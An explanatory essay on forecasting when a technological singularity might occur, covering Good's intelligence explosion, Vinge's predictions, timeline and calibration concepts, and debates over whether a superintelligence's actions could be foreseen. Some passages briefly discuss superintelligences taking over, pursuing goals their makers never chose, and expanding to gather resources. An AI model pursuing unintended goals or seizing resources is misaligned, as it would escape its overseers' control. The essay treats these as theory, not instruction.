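# Forecasting the date of a technological singularity

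## What is a technological singularity, and what is a timeline forecast?

A technological singularity is a proposed turning point in history at which intelligence greater than ours starts to drive technological progress. In most accounts, the new intelligence is artificial and progress becomes far faster. Some definitions add that nobody living before the turning point can predict what follows it. Mathematicians first discussed the idea in the middle of the twentieth century, then science fiction writers and later philosophers and economists took it up. People have predicted dates for it since the 1960s. The careful way to do this is a timeline forecast, in which the forecaster defines an event and spreads probability over the years when it might happen, instead of naming one year.

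### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating pace of technology and of changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam's one-sentence, secondhand account is the only record of the conversation. It mentions neither thinking machines nor a date, and Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought von Neumann was referring to ordinary progress.

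In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for a technological singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

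Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. He described a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates, but such a loop can also slow down. For example, progress slows if each new machine is ten percent better at design but the next improvement is twenty percent harder to find. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine whether design ability or the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster.

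Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, came to the subject through a problem in writing fiction. In a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine, quoted in Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, he complained that the coming change made it impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. He wrote that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, "so that the world remains intelligible".

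Ten years later Vinge turned the complaint into an essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. It describes four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge called superhuman intellect "the essence of the Singularity" and thought that without it the world would only get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. The essay's image of science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" became well known. The journalist Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty, so Vinge gave calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

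The term "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* defines the mathematical sense as a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. The curve of 1/*x* does this as *x* approaches zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where, in a line of Stephen Hawking's that the Long Now Foundation quotes, "our ability to predict the future would break down". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, drew on both senses but denied that anything need become infinite. The analogy with physics is also slightly inexact, because the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole, is what blocks an outside observer's view. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, therefore uses the horizon to explain why people cannot foresee what follows a technological singularity.

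### Three claims under one word

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson collected thirteen people's comments on Vinge's idea. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that people were using the word "singularity" for at least three separate claims. *Verticality* is the claim that progress becomes so fast that its graph is nearly vertical. *Superintelligence* is the claim that there will be minds much better than the best human minds at virtually every cognitive task. *Unpredictability* is the claim that people cannot know beforehand what the world will be like after the singularity.

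They tend to travel together, but any of them could be true alone.

Suppose engineers learn to run a software copy of a human brain, at normal speed and with normal abilities, and then make a billion copies of it. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, concludes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once mental capital can be copied in this way. This growth would not require verticality, because no mind in that economy would need to be smarter than the person whose brain the engineers scanned.

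Sandberg, following a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls superintelligence without verticality a "linear takeover". Human intelligence stays fixed at a level *X*, while machine intelligence grows along a straight line, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*, where *a* is its level today and *b* is its yearly gain. The machines catch up after (*X* − *a*)/*b* years. If *X* is 100, *a* is 20 and *b* is 4, that takes twenty years, and the machines keep gaining 4 points a year afterwards, with no acceleration. People might still report a sudden leap, because they notice differences in ability near the human level much more readily than differences far below it.

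An event can be unpredictable without involving machines or happening quickly. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points" at which a tiny push decides a large outcome. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* reprints some of his examples: a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that kindles a forest, and a word that sets the world fighting. At such a point, an observer cannot predict the outcome, such as which valley the rock will end up in.

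Bostrom asked Vinge which of the three features belonged to the definition: vertical progress, superintelligence or unpredictability. He wanted to know whether it would still be a singularity if progress went vertical and superintelligence appeared, but the aftermath turned out to be foreseeable. Vinge replied by reducing the idea to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and the second was that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He treated vertical progress as only a "plausible side effect".

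The reply also contains two claims about unpredictability that are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that nothing about the world after a singularity can be known in advance. The weak claim is that this world is much harder to foresee than the results of earlier changes were. Vinge thought the weak claim "still very credible". He admitted he had no conclusive argument for the strong one, but still believed it by intuition.

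### Nine meanings, nine kinds of date

After Bostrom's three claims, Sandberg reviewed the literature and found nine meanings of "singularity", with the same author often using several. This is a practical problem for forecasting, because a date marks something different under each meaning.

| Meaning in Sandberg's list | The claim | What a date would mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it | Often nothing: a plain exponential curve has no special point |
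| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Nothing, unless the process crosses some threshold |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | The tipping point, past which the loop sustains itself |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | The arrival of the first such mind |
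| Prediction horizon | Fast change or superhuman minds put the future out of sight | The limit of a given observer's foresight |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | The changeover |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings rewards and instability together | The crisis that ends the old pattern |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve | The moment when growth begins to slow |
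| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time | The date at which the formula reaches infinity |

Sandberg notes that few people, if any, believe in the last of these, although critics have often dismissed the whole subject as if everybody did. The inflexion point differs from the other meanings because somebody who forecasts it is forecasting the end of acceleration. Two people who share a meaning can still disagree about scale. The takeoff might happen in one machine or small group, or across the whole world economy, and it might last for hours or decades.

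Philosophers have since shortened the list. Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three senses of the term. In the loose sense, change gets ever faster, with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The moderate sense, which he adopts, is Good's intelligence explosion, with or without the infinities. Eden finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique, uses a less detailed definition, in which some quantity grows at an accelerating rate and the growth leads to a discontinuity in human history. That definition doesn't specify which quantity, or how sharp a break must be to count as a discontinuity.

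### What a timeline forecast is

In their classification of AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala separate dated predictions from scenarios and plans. Alan Turing made a dated prediction in 1950 when he said he expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2000. A scenario describes what would follow if some condition were met, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI turns out to be cheap to run and easy to copy. Timeline forecasts are dated predictions, but many also depend on a condition, such as governments not deliberately slowing AI down. These are conditional forecasts, and they don't cover what happens if the condition fails.

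A timeline forecast needs an event with a *resolution criterion*, a rule that settles whether the event has happened. "AI becomes smarter than people" lacks such a rule. A forecaster could instead predict when a leading AI company will have spent twelve months publishing research to which no human contributed ideas, code or text, as confirmed by three outside auditors. People should be able to agree on whether this happened, even if they disagree about whether it is interesting. Forecasters often date an observable *milestone* like this one instead of the singularity itself.

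Next comes a probability distribution over the date. Suppose that an imaginary forecaster, writing at the end of 2026, gives these figures for the auditors' event:

| Period | Chance that the event falls in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2035 | 25% | 25% |
| 2036–2045 | 25% | 50% |
| 2046–2060 | 15% | 65% |
| 2061–2100 | 15% | 80% |
| After 2100, or never | 20% | |

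The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, here the end of 2045. This forecast has no average date because it includes some chance that the event never happens, which is one reason forecasters quote medians.

The forecast gives a 50% chance that the event will happen by the end of 2045, though a newspaper might well report it as "expert predicts full automation of AI research in 2045". The middle half of the distribution runs from the end of 2035 to about 2087. If the 25% for 2036–2045 is spread evenly over its ten years, the chance that the event falls in 2045 itself is 2.5%. The forecaster puts the same 25% on the nine years before 2036, so with an even spread each of those years is slightly more likely than 2045. An arrival in 2031, or no arrival at all, would refute the claim "It will happen in 2045", but both are compatible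 with "50% by 2045".

The median can also move later as time passes without the event. This can look like backpedalling, even though the original forecast may have been sensible. If 2035 passes without the event and the forecaster learns nothing else, they remove the 25% probability assigned to the years now past. Half of the remaining 75% lies before the middle of 2058, so the median has moved more than twelve years later in nine years.

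A single outcome rarely shows that a forecaster's probability was wrong, since an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. An outsider can instead check the forecaster's *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If the forecaster is well calibrated, then over a few hundred forecasts, about half of the events given a 50% chance should have happened, and about a tenth of those given 10%. A forecaster can be well calibrated without having any insight, as when someone gives heads a 50% chance on every coin toss, but without calibration the percentages mean little. A singularity would presumably happen only once, so evidence about a forecaster's calibration has to come from other questions, and it is uncertain how well skill at those carries over.

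Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century was "more probable than not", which means a probability over 50% by the end of 2000. Vinge wrote that he would be "surprised" if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, but he gave no probability, and a person might be surprised by something with a 5% chance or a 20% one. Neither of them supplied a resolution criterion. The definition of a singularity can determine who wins a bet on its date, though Bostrom called the question of what counts as one purely verbal, and perhaps it is for a philosopher.

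If unpredictability is part of the definition of a singularity, a forecaster who correctly predicted both the event's date and its aftermath would have shown that it was not a singularity.

Vinge's 1993 essay gives a date for the singularity and also says that nobody can see past it. In a 1995 interview with *Wired* magazine, which Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions, Vinge explained the name by saying that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Many people since have made the same two claims, giving only a rough date. This raises the question of how they can know when the singularity will come if they know so little about what follows it.

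## Why would the future be unpredictable after a singularity?

Early in his career, Vinge published a story about a chimpanzee with computer-boosted intelligence. The obvious sequel was about the first human to get the same treatment, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI theory, quotes Vinge's account. A writer can tell readers that a character is a genius, but also has to think of the plans that the genius would make in the story.

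By 1993, Vinge was applying this lesson to the future as a whole. Science fiction writers had once been able to put the unknowable millions of years ahead, he wrote, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into it "soon". This was his "opaque wall". Even an interplanetary empire now seemed to belong to beings that people could not understand. Vinge didn't set out his reasoning in steps, but it comes to something like this:

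1. After a singularity, minds much smarter than ours will decide most of what happens.
2. People cannot predict what a much smarter mind will do.
3. Therefore, people cannot predict what will happen after a singularity.

If the argument works, it establishes strong unpredictability, which Yudkowsky later counted among three schools of thought about the singularity.

### Would smarter minds decide what happens?

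In the 1998 discussion that Hanson edited, the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that smarter minds would necessarily take charge. He gave the example of Richard Feynman, one of the cleverest physicists of his century, who never ran for president. Nielsen also pointed out that humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth, since they mostly live in different niches. If superintelligent machines wanted things that people don't, large parts of human life might continue much as before and be about as predictable as they are now.

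Vinge accepted that nobody dominates bacteria, and suggested that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck on Earth with us. The comparison is also less reassuring when people and bacteria compete, as in a lung infection, where the bacteria cannot anticipate the antibiotic.

The philosopher Max More objected that a superintelligence would still need money, the results of experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He expected it to speed up change without radically transforming the world. His objection seems right for a single superintelligence in its first months. It is less convincing for millions of them with their own factories, and More thought the effect would depend heavily on their number.

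### Why nobody could predict Deep Blue's moves

Suppose smarter minds do end up deciding most of what happens. The usual argument that people could not predict them starts from Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A programmer who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position could have played as well as it did by making the same moves. None of its programmers could play that well, so to build it they had to give up the ability to predict all its moves.

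Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the argument to predictions made without a machine's help. A programmer could find out Deep Blue's moves by running a second copy of it, but people forecasting what happens after a singularity have no superintelligence to run.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turned the same reasoning into a general proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions. Knowing its final goals doesn't change this, because the proof concerns the particular actions it takes to reach them.

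The proof covers only predictions that are both exact and consistent. A club player might correctly guess nineteen of a grandmaster's twenty moves but would still lose by playing those guesses, because the other guess was a blunder. Many good moves are easy to guess, such as taking back a piece or making the only legal move. Yampolskiy writes that his result doesn't rule out statistical predictions that beat chance.

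He also proposes measuring unpredictability by how much an observer's beliefs change on seeing what the machine does. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that this change is proportional to the gap in intelligence. He gives no measurements to support the rule, and it can't hold everywhere. At noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence can do no better than a child who has learned the right moves. Arbital makes an exception for domains like this, which are so simple and closed that people may already know the best play.

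A beginner cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, the beginner does know that the program won't reach out and upset the board. A superintelligence acting in the world would have no such limit, and it would also be working with things that people understand poorly, such as human psychology. People therefore probably could not reliably predict its specific actions.

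### Why a beginner can still predict the result

People might still be able to predict some outcomes after a singularity, even if they couldn't predict the actions that led to them. A beginner playing Magnus Carlsen, for years the world's highest-rated chess player, has little idea of his next move but can be almost sure that he will win. The stronger the opponent, the harder it is for the beginner to predict the moves and the easier it is to predict the result. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*.

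Arbital illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a beginner plays chess against Deep Blue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the beginner writes down a probability for every legal move. A beginner with no idea what Deep Blue will do could give each of twenty moves 5% and be well calibrated. The thought experiment then replaces Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that picks its moves at random according to the beginner's probabilities. The beginner has the same expectations about the next move of both opponents, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* makes a similar comparison and explains that an observer can expect the same moves from two players but different results because the observer isn't logically omniscient. The beginner cannot work out where every possible series of moves would lead.

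A surprising move should also change the beginner's expectations in opposite directions, depending on the opponent. Deep Blue estimates the expected value of each move and plays the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the beginner gave the natural-looking move *x* a 60% chance and the odd-looking move *z* a 2% chance. If Deep Blue plays *z*, the move is probably much better than it looked, so the beginner should expect a worse game. If RandomBlue plays *z*, it has probably just drawn a bad move at random, and the beginner's prospects improve.

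A beginner can predict the result of a game against Deep Blue only by knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win. If a superintelligence has unknown goals, we could predict that it will achieve them and still not know what the world will be like. It could be full of contented people or, in an example of Bostrom's, contain the greatest possible number of park benches. The beginner's prediction also depends on being much the weaker player. Someone watching Deep Blue play another Deep Blue knows that both are trying to win, but not which of them will, and a world of rival superintelligences might be similarly hard to predict.

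People may be able to predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals, because many goals call for the same means. AI theorists call this tendency instrumental convergence. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. They might recognise that its metal pipes needed to keep their shape and that its superconducting cables moved electrical energy efficiently, without learning what the energy was for. Even though Yampolskiy's paper argues for unpredictability, he accepts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, whatever their final goals are.

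The prediction that a superintelligence would collect energy is also less informative than the one in Arbital's chess example. The people in that example have the machine in front of them, but somebody looking ahead to a singularity has only the general argument. The prediction doesn't tell them what the world would look like once the superintelligence had enough energy.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

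The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the future is unpredictable for a different reason, which doesn't involve superhuman minds. He was arguing against *historicism*, his word for the belief that history follows laws or patterns that people can use to predict its course. His main example was Marx. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had most of his case ready by 1935 but thought it showed only that historicism was a poor method. In a 1957 preface, he wrote that he had since refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons".

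McDonough (2021) sets out Popper's argument in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*. Popper argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that people cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods, so they cannot predict the future course of history. He also concluded that there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore collapses.

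McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would soon outrun its food supply and starve. Malthus used the best knowledge of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

The central step in Popper's argument is that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof, and he gave a complicated formal proof elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the result is that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results. If that is correct, a superintelligence couldn't foresee its own discoveries either.

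People can't predict the full content of a discovery before it is made, because anybody who could write out next year's proof today would already have the proof. But they can predict that a discovery will come, or what it will make possible. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Scientists can sometimes identify such capabilities early by applying known physical laws to machines that nobody can build yet. Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false, since a technology might be physically possible but too difficult ever to develop.

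The step from knowledge to history also has a gap, because new knowledge can influence history strongly without influencing every part of it. Popper himself said that his argument "does not refute the possibility of every kind of social prediction". He allowed conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, but ruled out unconditional prophecy about society. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and society is neither. As a Mises Wire article notes, a defender of Marx could reply that Marx described tendencies and never said they were inevitable.

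Popper's argument applied just as well in 1957 as it does now, so it gives no reason to expect prediction to become impossible at a singularity in particular. It does suggest that forecasts go out of date as discoveries accumulate, which matters if a singularity makes them accumulate faster. Suppose that thirty years of discoveries at today's pace are enough to make a forecast useless. If research ran ten times as fast, the same number of discoveries would take three years, and an equally skilled forecaster could see only a tenth as many years ahead.

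### What Bostrom thought people could predict

In his comment for the 1998 discussion, Bostrom regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. The strong claim of unpredictability would undermine forecasts of everything else that happens after the event. He argued that if people believed it, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity turn out well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their present actions.

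This objection shows that nobody can consistently believe in strong unpredictability and also recommend a course of action for the sake of what comes after the singularity. Strong unpredictability may still be true, and trying to steer may be pointless. Vinge came close to doing both in his 1993 essay. He compared the singularity to an avalanche and wrote that people were free to set its initial conditions in ways that made the result less harmful, though it might be unclear which nudge was the right one.

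Bostrom then made some predictions of his own, which Yampolskiy reprints at length. The most concrete is that a superintelligence would expand into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The reasoning resembles the argument about energy, in that almost any large goal is easier to reach with more matter. This assumes that the superintelligence has a large goal, since one whose only goal was to solve a single equation and then switch itself off would have no reason to expand.

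Bostrom also thought that if several independent agents were competing, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. An agent that squandered its resources would lose ground to those that didn't. But he suspected there might not be several agents, in which case the prediction wouldn't apply.

Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion was that the values of a superintelligence's makers limit the future to a fairly small number of end states. People will build the first superintelligence, so they can influence what it values, and its technology will then let it reshape the world to fit those values. Bostrom proposed listing the values that influential people would plausibly hold at the time. Each value has an *attractor*, the state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever that value favours. Under his "track hypothesis", the world would get onto a track towards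 one of these attractors and follow it to the end.

Someone could accept the hypothesis and still know rather little about the future. If the winning value is pleasure, it may be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter produces the most of it, and even harder to imagine what life in such a world would be like. Bostrom thought posthumans might be as incomprehensible to people in this sense as people are to goldfish, but that people could still usefully predict much of what posthumans did.

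The weaker part of the hypothesis is its list of possible goals, which is short only if the makers succeed in giving the machine their values. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would get unintended values only through "a serious mistake", and he found it hard to see why anybody would choose to build one with park benches as its goal. But a machine could end up with such a goal without anybody choosing it. If such mistakes are likely, the list is long, because it has to include every goal that a machine might acquire by accident.

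Vinge's wall also suggests that the future gets harder to see the further away it is. In a counterexample from Bostrom's 2009 essay, a traveller's whereabouts may be highly unpredictable one hour into a journey but predictable after five hours, when she will be at her destination. Similarly, the end state of a superintelligent civilisation might be easier to predict than its first decade. As with Deep Blue, the observer has to know where the traveller is going.

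### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

Nielsen thought people were asking too much of prediction. In his view, an event is predictable if there is good reason to consider some outcomes more likely than others. Nobody could be certain before the 1996 US presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who had followed the campaign could say it was very likely. By this standard, strong unpredictability means that no forecast about the world after a singularity is better than a guess. Mitchell Porter, another participant in the 1998 debate, announced that he had discovered what would happen by listing some possibilities and flipping a coin.

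We can easily do better than Porter's coin, because some things are impossible for anyone. Nielsen's first example was signalling faster than light. Under Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, such a signal would allow messages into the past, so it is probably impossible however clever the sender is. His second was copying an unknown quantum state. Two groups showed in 1982 that no device could do this, using only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. People can therefore find more limits to a superintelligence's powers without any new physics. Some limits also come from mathematics. Computer scientists have proved that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value.

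AI Impacts, a research group, uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball bounces off one of the table's disks, any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces, the uncertainty has grown about 244 million times, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict the thirteenth bounce. It could still use the flippers to influence the ball's path, so a limit on prediction does not always limit control.

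In his reply to Nielsen, Vinge agreed that these limits made some clear goals unattainable. He had earlier suggested, perhaps through one of his fictional characters, that after a singularity any goal might be attainable if people could state it and measure success objectively.

The predictions are reliable only if the physics behind them is correct. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although they were the same species, and that it would be odd if our generation were the first to have the true laws of the universe. The absence of alien visitors slightly supports the light-speed limit, since it would be even harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible. Mathematical proofs are safer because new physics can't refute them, though it might make possible a kind of computer that they don't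 cover.

Most of these predictions also only rule things out. They rule out a galactic empire with instant communication, but they can't be used to predict whether there will be an empire, or people in it. Nielsen was not sure that anyone could say much about politics, society and the economy, since twentieth-century forecasters had found it hard enough to predict them in their own society.

### Ants, goldfish and "qualitatively less understandable"

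Instead of an argument, some defenders of strong unpredictability offered the analogy that a posthuman will be to us as we are to an insect. Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of human enhancement, thought the analogy suggested that posthumans may be partly predictable. Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, so a fair test is whether the simple model of the world built into an insect works on humans. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, some of which really are trying to catch them, and ants and cockroaches have done well around humans for thousands of years. People might likewise predict some posthuman behaviour at the level they can grasp, without following the thinking behind it.

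Finney's examples are the insects that did well. A butterfly's model doesn't help it deal with a car windscreen or a field sprayed with insecticide, which are the encounters that matter most to it. Evolution also fitted insects to a world that had long contained large animals, whereas nobody has yet had any experience with superintelligences.

Vinge preferred to compare humans trying to understand a superhuman mind to goldfish trying to understand people, and Hanson rejected the comparison. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, not because it is a certain distance below them on a scale of intelligence. Humans have language and general reasoning, so he thought they could understand the general nature of a smarter mind if somebody explained it. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, likened human and superhuman minds to computers with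 different amounts of memory. He thought a difference in kind would be more like the difference between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence of such a difference above the human level.

The best reply to this is in Vinge's 1993 essay, which argues that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a human insight, so speed and time are not always enough. Hanson could answer that the dog, like the goldfish, is below the threshold of general reasoning. The disagreement is then about whether that is the last such threshold or just the last one people have crossed, and nobody in the exchange had evidence on this.

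Even if Hanson was right, he showed at most that people could understand a smarter mind after an explanation. This helps forecasters less than it seems to, because they have to make their predictions before anyone exists who could give that explanation.

Vinge still leaned towards the strong claim, but he had come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a human mind and would just have extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for people who might otherwise think seriously about the aftermath, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded anyone for trying. Vinge didn't, but he said that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly.

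In a post of 7 September 1998, Hanson wrote that it was hard to object much to Vinge's milder wording, "qualitatively less understandable", and that their real disagreement was about timing. Most people would accept that a billion years of progress could produce a world we can barely imagine. Vinge thought a few years might be enough once superhuman AI arrived. Nine days later, Vinge restated his position and added that the form of the posthuman world was "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson gave up and concluded that Vinge meant little more than that superhumans would bring big changes.

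That is a little unfair, because Vinge's phrase includes a comparison with the advances of the past. The comparison can be roughly tested, and the result depends on whether it concerns foresight or understanding. People have mostly failed to foresee major changes. Bostrom's 2009 essay cites the economist Robert Heilbroner, who argued that until about the eighteenth century almost everybody expected material life to stay the same. Hardly anyone foresaw the Industrial Revolution, whereas thousands of people have written about a singularity in advance. But somebody from 1700 could have understood a steam engine after an hour beside one, while Vinge claims that an hour might not be enough to understand a superintelligence's inventions.

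A singularity would not make the future completely unpredictable. People can already rule out some futures, and they could predict much more about a superintelligence if they knew its goals, but they could not reliably predict its particular actions. Forecasting a given number of years ahead would also be harder than it was during earlier changes if discoveries came much faster or if nobody knew the goals of the most powerful minds. A singularity might meet neither condition. If engineers copied a few ordinary human minds and ran them at ordinary speed, forecasting might be about as hard as it is today.

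Neither claim implies a permanent limit on prediction. Michael Lorrey, a contributor to the email debate, argued that Vinge had described a horizon, which recedes as people and their tools get smarter. Vinge agreed that it would look like that to someone who became superhuman. He kept the word "singularity" partly because he expected the change to be as great as an embryo's development into a child, which nobody would describe as seeing past a horizon. A forecaster in 2026 still faces that horizon, but will probably see further by 2036.

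## Can an event be dated if its aftermath cannot be predicted?

Estimating an event's date doesn't require predicting its aftermath, because the date depends on what happens beforehand. An obstetrician can estimate when a baby will be born from when the pregnancy began and how long pregnancies usually last, without knowing what the child will do for a living. A forecaster can likewise study what might bring about a singularity, such as faster chips, better algorithms and the money to pay for both, without knowing what would follow. Vinge therefore didn't contradict himself in 1993 when he gave a range of years for the event and said that nobody could see past it.

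An event's aftermath can also be easier to predict than its date. Seismologists can describe fairly well what a large earthquake would do to a particular city, but they cannot say in which year it will strike. The probability of both a date *T* and a state of the world afterwards *W* is P(*T*, *W*) = P(*T*) × P(*W* | *T*). The timeline forecast is P(*T*). Someone who knows nothing about the aftermath has to spread P(*W* | *T*) over every possible world, but this does not change P(*T*).

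The date may still be very uncertain for other reasons. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on a public forecasting platform, comes with a list of factors that users think could change the answer, including a collapse in funding for AI companies, delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid, export controls and a war over Taiwan. All of these would happen before the event. The date is hard to forecast because people know too little about the years leading up to it, including discoveries nobody has made yet.

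People's beliefs about the aftermath can also affect the date. Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco centres on whether an intelligence explosion is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent one. If enough people fear the aftermath, governments may act and the date may move. A forecaster therefore has to guess how widespread that fear will become, but not whether it is justified.

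All this assumes that people can identify the event without referring to its aftermath. In 1618, people in Prague could report that some Protestant nobles had thrown two royal governors and a secretary out of a castle window, but not that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because the war got its name from what happened over the next three decades. The tipping point of an intelligence explosion is also defined by what follows it. A forecaster can date the automation of AI research from its causes, but to call that date the tipping point, they must also predict that the feedback loop will keep going afterwards.

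### When the singularity is the horizon itself

The problem is worse if a singularity is defined only by its unpredictability. In 1997, members of the Extropians email list were discussing "evil goo", self-copying machines designed to do harm. Dan Clemmensen proposed bringing about the singularity before anyone learned how to make it. He added that he used the word as Vinge did, for "the point in the future past which prediction becomes meaningless". His proposal is hard to reconcile with this definition, because anyone who hopes that a singularity will protect people from goo is making a prediction about what comes after it.

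Bostrom (1997) replied on 1 September that the definition made the singularity "observer-moment relative", meaning that whether it happened would depend on who was looking and when. If Bostrom found a way to predict anything meaningful about the future of intelligence, no singularity would occur for him, even if change became immensely fast and computing power grew explosively. He preferred to use "singularity" for those developments, whether or not anyone could predict their outcome. He suggested calling Clemmensen's concept "the horizon", a name he hoped people would be less likely to use as an excuse for closing their minds.

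Suppose a forecaster in 2026 can say something useful about the next twenty years, so her prediction horizon is 2046. If her foresight stays the same, her horizon in 2036 will be 2056, and she will never reach it. If better methods let her see twenty-five years ahead by 2036, her horizon will be 2061, fifteen years later than it was a decade earlier. A colleague who can see only five years ahead in 2026 puts the horizon at 2031. These dates depend on how far each forecaster can see at least as much as they depend on AI.

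The horizon would stay at 2046 only if her foresight shrank by exactly one year every year. Vinge's image of an opaque wall implies this, but it also requires something at that date to block the view. For Vinge, that was the arrival of superhuman minds. A forecaster can date that arrival directly and leave the horizon out of the definition. If strong unpredictability were true, the horizon would fall on the date of the arrival for everyone able to see that far. If only the weak claim is true, the two dates differ, because a forecaster can already predict a little about the period after the arrival, such as that no superintelligence will send signals faster than light.

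### When it comes in stages

A singularity might also consist of several successive events. Hanson and Vinge's dispute over timing concerned two of them, the arrival of superhuman AIs and the transformation of the world that would follow. Human engineers will largely determine when the AIs appear, but how long the transformation takes depends on the AIs.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) identifies three steps in the outlook now common among people who work on AI and its safety: AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Anyone who dates the transformation must therefore predict something about life after superintelligence, namely how quickly it could change factories, laws and habits.

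People disagreed about this delay in the 1990s. Finney (1998) thought that new ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, producing a "social shear" between people who pushed ahead and people who hung back. Hanson replied that people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice, and that the rate at which society absorbs change had long limited growth. If Hanson was right, the transformation could come decades after the first superintelligence, and a good forecast of its arrival would be of little use for predicting when people's lives would change.

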